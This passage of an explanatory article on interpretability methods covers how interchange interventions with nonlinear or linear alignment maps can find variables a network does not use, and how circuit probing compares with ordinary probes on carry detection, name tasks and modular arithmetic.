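3. Swap one of these coordinates between two different inputs. No single input produces the resulting mixture, so the proof can still choose which activation the inverse map turns it into.
4. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap. Choose an activation that makes the network give this answer.

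In the carry example, the mixture identifies both 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, and the inverse map turns it into an activation for which the network outputs 81. The map does the calculation and the network only has to convert that activation into an answer, so this can work even if the network doesn't represent a carry.

The last assumption ensures that the network also gives the right answer without an intervention. A network that cannot do the task violates this assumption, but the same construction can still make it produce the algorithm's answer after every swap between different inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore be high even for a network that has learned nothing.

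### From existence to experiments

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity, using invertible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. In the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. The perfect matches on untrained models held for every size of Pythia tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even with full training.

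The clearest demonstration used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. There are two ways to compute the same logical function:

(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R)

The first algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as intermediate variables, while the second computes Q and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one set of networks to represent the first pair in the second layer, and another set to represent the second pair. Linear maps on this layer could distinguish the algorithms, with almost 100% accuracy for the one the network was trained on but only about 75% or 65% for the other. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored nearly the same, so the test could no longer identify the right one.

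Training did not always find a suitable map. In a task that compares pairs of vectors, one algorithm's only variable was the first vector, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. With only 1,000 training examples, a nonlinear map could reach over 99% accuracy on those examples, which suggests that it had memorised them. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but does not guarantee that a map of practical size can represent it.

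The required map also became simpler during training. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start, although the model began to learn the name task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

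This pattern suggests that training makes the variable easier to access, and perhaps linear. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

The non-linear representation dilemma is the choice between restricted and unrestricted maps. A linear map can miss nonlinear features, while a flexible enough map can find features that the network does not have. Probes have the same problem. An MLP probe can itself compute a maximum from numbers the network stores, just as a nonlinear alignment map can compute the answer from two stored inputs. Intervening on the network does not remove the problem, because the researcher has trained the map to produce the expected answers.

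### Testing the map on new inputs

Probe researchers already use several controls against this kind of error, and most have a causal counterpart. One control is to test the map on inputs unlike its training data. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a successful map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

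This is a strong reply to the results on untrained language models, since it suggests that those maps had learned something specific to the names. But testing on new inputs does not solve the problem in general, because a map that has learned a general rule can pass, just as an MLP probe that has learned to add can handle new pairs of numbers. In the task that compares pairs of vectors, nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks even though the test vectors were newly generated. The maps in the experiment with two logical algorithms also worked on new inputs.

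Comparing trained and untrained networks also helps, but only if the map is weak enough for their scores to differ, which they won't if it reaches 100% on both. Comparing how complex the map must be for each network is more informative, much as description length accounts for how hard a probe is to learn. Even then, the trained network might need a simpler map only because training made the inputs easier to read.

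*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: requiring each variable to have its own separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. The third safeguard cannot be enough if the map is unrestricted, because the theorem also covers changes to several variables at once.

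### Are linear maps safe?

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps, the simplest response to the problem with flexible ones, is not enough. A linear map can still connect a direction that the network does not use to one that changes its answer.

Suppose that an activation has two relevant coordinates. The first, c, is 1 if an addition has a carry and −1 if it does not, but the network ignores it. The second, s, is normally near 0. If it rises above 2, the answer goes up by 10, and if it falls below −2, the answer goes down by 10. Now use the map

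φ(c, s) = (c, s − 2c)

Swapping the first transformed coordinate and undoing the map gives

s_new = s_base + 2(c_source − c_base)

If the base problem has a carry and the source problem does not, s falls by 4 and the answer falls by 10. If both problems have a carry or neither does, nothing changes. The network behaves exactly as if it used c to store the carry, even though only the map connects c to s.

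A rotation is less likely to mislead because it cannot amplify the difference in c. If s is the same for both problems, a swap along a single rotated direction can change s by at most half the difference in c. In this example, that limit is 1, which is too small to change the answer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can create the same illusion, but under stricter conditions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit addition problems right. Earlier work had failed to find it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues allowed a rotation followed by any invertible linear map on two coordinates, and with this small extension they could change the tens digit as the carry algorithm predicts.

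They then moved activations to many points in the plane of these two coordinates. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. Ordinary activations all lay in a region where the answer did not change. They considered whether a subject is singular or plural to be a genuine feature, and for that feature the activations instead lay in the regions that produced the matching verb.

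Deleting the plane reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1%. Together, this result and the positions of the ordinary activations are good evidence that the model adds without relying on this supposed carry. The deletion result alone does not prove this, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model may store a carry elsewhere or nonlinearly, or it may have none, if it adds by combining angles as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose.

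The illusion arises because distributed alignment search fits the map to the network's answers. Some interventions avoid this. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT with directions from a probe trained only to read the board. Darade and Thorat replaced the information from D's token without using a map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that a probe's direction could still happen to affect an unrelated output, but nobody has trained it to do so.

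### Circuit probing

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used an earlier method to search for the part of a layer that computes a proposed variable. The method switches off some of the layer's neurons and leaves the rest unchanged. It learns which neurons to keep by training the selection so that their outputs are similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different otherwise.

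A simple classifier then tests the result by storing one example output for each value and assigning each new output to the most similar example. If the test succeeds, the researcher can switch off the selected neurons to find out whether the network needs them.

Lepori and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer that computes (a² + b) mod 113. The task requires a² but not b². Linear and MLP probes still recovered b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing reached 54.9%. Chance is 50% because a square modulo 113 usually comes from two different values of b.

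The ordinary probes succeed because b² depends only on b, so a probe on the raw one-hot inputs would also score 100%. The same applies to a². Probes could read a² almost from the start of training, whereas circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. The network answered new problems almost perfectly by epoch 17,500.

In another experiment, a network had to choose between two tasks. Both used a mod 29, but the first also used b mod 31, and the second used c mod 23. Linear probes and circuit probing found only the variables that the current task needed. MLP probes also recovered the variable needed only for the other task, so the gap between linear and MLP probes appeared for a quantity that the network did not use.

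Switching off neurons also showed that the network kept some of its computation for the two tasks separate. Removing the circuit for b mod 31 reduced accuracy to 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second. Removing the circuit for c mod 23 reduced accuracy on the second task to 4.8% but left the first at 48%. By comparison, amnesic probing, which erases all the information a linear probe could use to predict a variable, reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 5% in every case.

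The damage was so broad because erasing a variable can also erase the input it depends on. In the network that computes (a² + b) mod 113, a linear probe can get b² from the identity of b. Removing all linear information about b² therefore removes much of the information about b, which the network needs. Accuracy falls as a result, so the network appears to use b² even though it doesn't.

Circuit probing can produce a similar error if researchers look only at how ablation affects performance. Ablating the neurons it selected for b² also destroyed the network's performance, although the classifier had shown that they did not compute b². The ablation is informative only when the classifier first shows that the selected neurons compute the variable.

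A failed first test is harder to interpret in larger models. Lepori and colleagues caution that their method can provide evidence that a model computes a variable, but cannot yet show that the model doesn't compute it. The method also cannot replace one value of a variable with another, so it cannot test whether changing a carry from 1 to 0 would lower the answer by exactly 10.
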